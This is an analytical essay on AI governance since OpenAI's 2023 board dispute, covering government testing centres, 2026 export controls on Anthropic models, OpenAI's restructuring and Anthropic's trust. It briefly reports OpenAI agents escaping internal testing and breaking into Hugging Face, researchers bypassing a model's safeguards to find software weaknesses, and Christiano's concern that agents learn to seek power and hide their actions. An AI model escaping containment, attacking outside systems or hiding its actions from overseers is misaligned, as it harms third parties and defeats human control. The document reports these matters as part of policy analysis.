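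The institutes hired some well-known safety researchers. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded a research nonprofit, became the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had joined the UK institute by 2024 and later became its chief scientist. The institutes would have needed such researchers even without the dispute. Christiano and Irving had both left OpenAI years before it, and neither is known to have cited it as a reason for joining a government.

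Both men have since taken jobs outside government. Irving leads Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he still wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which government testers are well placed to verify.

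The institutes' budgets offer little sign that the dispute helped the institutes. The US center gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Resolution's grant would fund the US center at that level for 16 years. An institute this small will struggle to compete with private funders, let alone AI companies, for senior researchers.

Safety advocates defended the US institute when it faced staff cuts in February 2025. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to deal with AI safety. But his group had wanted federal oversight since June 2023, so its support does not show that the dispute changed anyone's mind.

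### New names and more agreements

In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which The Daily Signal took as a sign that the administration was embracing AI development. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Federal officials had by then adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI. Some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

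Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, but testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the US center test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

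The most likely cause was Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Its hacking ability alarmed officials, and the administration began work on an executive order. Nothing suggests that officials were thinking about OpenAI's old board.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Developers and officials would choose some of those partners together.

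The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that excelled at biology but not at hacking would apparently not be covered. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in this decision and does not mention the department's testing center.

The order also stated that it was not intended to create compulsory licences, but this statement applied only to the section on early access. Another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

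### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the ban took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

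The department acted after Amazon researchers reported bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and using it to find weaknesses in software. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the danger to that of a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check the claim.

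Alan Rozenshtein, who had co-written the 2023 article calling corporate self-regulation a chimera, examined the legal basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He thought the department was probably relying on regulations that let it demand an export licence by letter, without notice. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. He found the authority plausible but doubted that it covered everything the department wanted. Using American software from abroad has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that.

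Export controls are also a clumsy safety measure. They depend on who is using a model, so a company that could verify nationality might keep offering a dangerous model to Americans. They can also shut out a company's own foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that named partners would no longer need a licence, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

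The government made Anthropic withdraw its best models within hours and kept them off the general market for more than two weeks. Anthropic's staff could not overturn the order by threatening to leave, which is how OpenAI's staff had helped overturn their board's decision.

### A licensing system in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Altman said the government had asked for the delay. In early July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

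Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he wrote that what happened to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product will probably agree to a "voluntary" request. Conner returned to the subject in October in the legal publication Lawfare. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, drew the same conclusion in June.

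The government had gained a real say over releases, but two cases in one month hardly amount to a system, and OpenAI was under no known legal obligation to comply. An ordinary licensing law would also set a standard for companies to meet and a way to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a rule could end the UK institute's early access to American models.

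Trump's AI framework lets companies submit closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, for voluntary review, but it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

Some of the suspicion concerns Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Just Security reported speculation that the export controls were connected to that dispute, and it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, but it does not rule out favouritism, because Anthropic had received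 an order rather than a request.

The James Madison Institute had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. It preferred voluntary testing, with companies sharing new models a few weeks before release. The June episode supports the institute's warning but not its case for voluntary testing, because Anthropic's nearly two years of work with government testers did not protect it.

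Conner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set rules. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government disclosed its action and the company could go to court. Congress might also be able to override the decision. These protections would make political abuse harder, although a court would need reliable evidence about the model, including some from outside the company that developed it.

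### Who hears the results

The US center no longer publishes its evaluations of advanced models. In June the White House told it to stop, citing national security, according to Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed report could help attackers, but testers could tell the public what a model can do without describing the methods. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported.

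When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but the public learned of the government's verdict from the company being tested rather than from the center.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, help from its staff and a large amount of computing power. These resources would help a center with $10 million a year, but the center would then depend on a developer for some of what it needs to judge that developer, much as OpenAI's board depended on Microsoft.

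The center is also not well protected from politicians. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still starting the job. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Fall resigned in July after about three months. The head of the center's parent agency has been filling in since.

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's appointees. Critics told ABC News that the White House might then soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. If the center's findings stayed inside the White House, the public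 and Congress would still depend on what officials and companies chose to tell them, even if the center had more money.

In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept to the pact.

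## Board seats, trusts and charters since 2023

Some safety advocates still cared about company governance after 2023. In 2025 they fought hard to preserve the power of OpenAI's nonprofit board by appealing to state governments.

### OpenAI's plan to sideline its nonprofit

The nonprofit board still had final authority over OpenAI after Sam Altman returned, but the company soon wanted a different structure. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says his dismissal and return "kicked off" the restructuring effort. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the whole business. The nonprofit would have owned some of the corporation's shares and supported charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. But the nonprofit would have lost control of the company, including its board's power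 to dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI was a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan in court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general oversees charities that hold assets in the state.

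The campaign Not For Private Gain wrote to both officials in April 2025 to oppose the plan. Its organizers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; lawyers from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; and Encode. Encode also campaigned for California's AI safety law, so it was trying to regulate AI companies and protect OpenAI's board at about the same time.

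On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but the revised plan still removed the caps on investors' profits. The campaigners wrote again a week later. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the legal arguments in a petition against the conversion "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

It is hard to say how much the campaign achieved. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 after hearing of OpenAI's plans, six months before the campaign's letter. Her office says OpenAI changed course after prompting from her and Bonta, though officials have a reason to credit themselves. The attorneys general would have been involved without the campaigners, but the campaigners probably made it harder for them to accept a weak deal.

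### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced similar conditions and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The table compares the best-known terms with the signed text.

| Reported term | In the California memorandum | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
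| A 26% stake for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | The percentage could fall if OpenAI issues more shares |
| Power over the company's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them, and it can remove them, as long as it holds special "Class N" shares | Other shareholders can remove some directors too |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require precautions or halt a release, even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds | An unpublished document from September 2024 describes its powers more fully |
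| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Some nonprofit directors must be available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The public does not learn what they discuss |
| 21 days' notice | Required before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general gets time to object, but no veto |
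| A nonprofit-only director | At least one, besides the committee's chair, within a year | The director need not know anything about AI safety |

The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expressed concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The campaigners also could not tell whether the nonprofit had got a fair price for giving up its claim to all profits above the caps, because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about either.

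The nonprofit's stake also affects who can remove directors. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match ownership, investors holding the other 74 percent would need about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds without the nonprofit. That would be difficult today, but easier if the nonprofit's percentage fell.

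The most valuable concession is probably the rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. The rule does not clearly cover other decisions where money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision.

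The nonprofit still lost its final authority over the whole business, and OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence once the company built it is gone. OpenAI's charter survives, including the pledge to help a safety-conscious rival, but the pledge is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain considers it not legally binding. The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still thought it contrary to OpenAI's mission.

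### The first year of oversight

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so the delays may have had little effect on OpenAI.

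That summer brought a harder challenge, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over a weekend. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test by 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the company realised its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

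It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its power to halt a release would not have helped, because the agents escaped during internal testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded stronger isolation or better monitoring if it had understood the problem. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

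The committee consists of part-time directors. In September the campaigners found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The directors can remedy this because the memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee still lacks staff a year later, it may have asked for too little.

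### A safety researcher joins the board

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for naming another nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot vote there. The OpenAI Foundation said he would remain a senior adviser at the US government's testing center and recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He had already worked for the government for more than two years, so his career moved in the opposite direction from the popular account of a shift from board seats to government.

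Christiano joined despite his concerns about the risks of AI, not because he thought OpenAI was safe. He wrote that AI might soon be able to automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and he feared this could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they were doing. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

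Christiano thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He believed that governments would have to coordinate, both within and between countries. In the meantime, he thought, a company could reduce the risk a lot on its own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about its precautions. He evidently saw the board seat as useful alongside government action.

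He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by what they can verify. This partly answers Benjamin Hoffman's objection that the 2017 board seat would serve as an endorsement of OpenAI. But outsiders cannot verify much of what the committee does, including which releases it has delayed.

Christiano has since criticised the industry more sharply. In November he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently entered the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk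 next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

In 2023 Altman reportedly tried to have Helen Toner removed over a paper that criticised OpenAI. Christiano went much further, asking OpenAI to stop some of its central research. He could do so in public, which suggests that directors now have more freedom to criticise the company, though he had been on the board for only about two months.

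The scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Of the nonprofit's 11 directors, only Christiano and Kolter do not also sit on the company's board. In July, OpenAI had added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are also OpenAI customers.

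The overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit because nine people would have to supervise themselves. OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, when it could have met the requirement by taking an existing director off the company's board. But the agreement only guarantees that two nonprofit directors will be independent of the company's board, and Christiano's successor could worry much less about AI.

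### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust before the OpenAI dispute. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), published three weeks before Altman's dismissal, explained that the trustees hold a special class of shares. These shares let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. According to Anthropic, the number would rise with time and as the company raised more money. This design is sensible because safety-minded investors usually lose influence as a company raises more. The trust can now appoint and remove four of seven directors.

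Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), the seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company that owns a single special share. A majority of the founders decides how to use those votes and can therefore elect the other three directors. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders.

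The trust could lose its majority on Anthropic's board. For one of the trust's four directors, a board committee can reject the trust's choice and let Anthropic's employees vote on it, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. In a serious dispute, the trust might control three directors and the founders three, and employees would fill the seventh seat by vote, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did to get their way in 2023.

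The trust also depends heavily on its members. It has room for five trustees but had only four in October 2026: Neil Shah, the chair and a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The trustees choose new members themselves. They seem well qualified to resist pressure from a company, but none is mainly known for work on AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring the board to make the final decision about releasing a dangerous model.

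A trust with more power might not be safer. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that directors who do not answer to investors can harm both the company and their own cause. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let an independent board protect the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories, and several US state pension funds sold their Unilever shares. Unilever then transferred the rights to another seller, so sales continued. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in a similar way in 2023, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

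They preferred one feature of Anthropic's structure, a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors remove the trust's directors, though they accepted that it could also stop those directors from protecting safety. The share listing, which came after their paper, gave the founders so many votes that other investors would probably struggle to use such a switch without them.

Their warning applies best to boards with broad and vague missions. A committee that can only require precautions or delay a model has fewer ways to overreach than a board that can dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining why. If the committee wrongly delays a model, the company can release it later, but the release of a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

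In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety commitments to pause development unilaterally. The trust did not prevent this, though its trustees may have agreed with the decision.

### Legal backing and the weaknesses of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had poor information, little support from staff, a powerful investor working against them, and nobody outside the company to enforce their decision. The new arrangements address these weaknesses very unevenly.

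Access to information has improved most, at least on paper. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly get, plus any extra material they receive about safety. Altman, who allegedly kept information from the old board, could not lawfully keep these documents from Kolter. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's managers themselves did not know what their own agents were doing. The committee needs its own experts to find things that managers have missed.

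The California memorandum contains no measures to win the loyalty of OpenAI's staff. The committee may need that loyalty less than the old board did, since employees are unlikely to resign together over a delayed model. They might do so if it blocked a product on which the value of their shares depended. At Anthropic, a vote might settle a dispute peacefully, but employees with valuable shares could also vote to protect their wealth.

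Investors still have much influence. The memorandum forbids OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' profits when they make decisions about safety, but their reasoning is hard to check. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI no longer has to buy its computing only from Microsoft, but it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. Bills that large make it hard for OpenAI to delay its best product. Anthropic will face similar pressure because it is losing billions of dollars and will have to ask its new shareholders for patience, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

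Enforcement has changed most since 2023, when OpenAI's board had no outside authority on its side. California can now sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. Both attorneys general can also act if nonprofit directors neglect their duty to the mission, for instance by approving a dangerous release for commercial reasons. By September 2026, Bonta's office was investigating the Hugging Face incident. But a court cannot make researchers stay at a company whose board they distrust, and a lawsuit could take far longer than the five days in which OpenAI's old board lost.

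This remedy is also hard to copy. The attorneys general had so much leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and needed them not to object to its restructuring. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, and no similar agreement protects its trust. To bind Anthropic and its competitors equally, governments would need ordinary legislation of the kind Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

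Neither company's safeguards have yet faced an open conflict. Kolter met no resistance when he asked for delays, so nobody knows what would happen if Altman refused one. OpenAI's nonprofit is not known to have removed any of the company's directors, and Anthropic's trustees are not known to have overruled its founders. OpenAI's listing could bring an early test, because the company would need the nonprofit's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. Nine of the 11 people deciding whether to approve the shares would also be directors of the company seeking to sell them.
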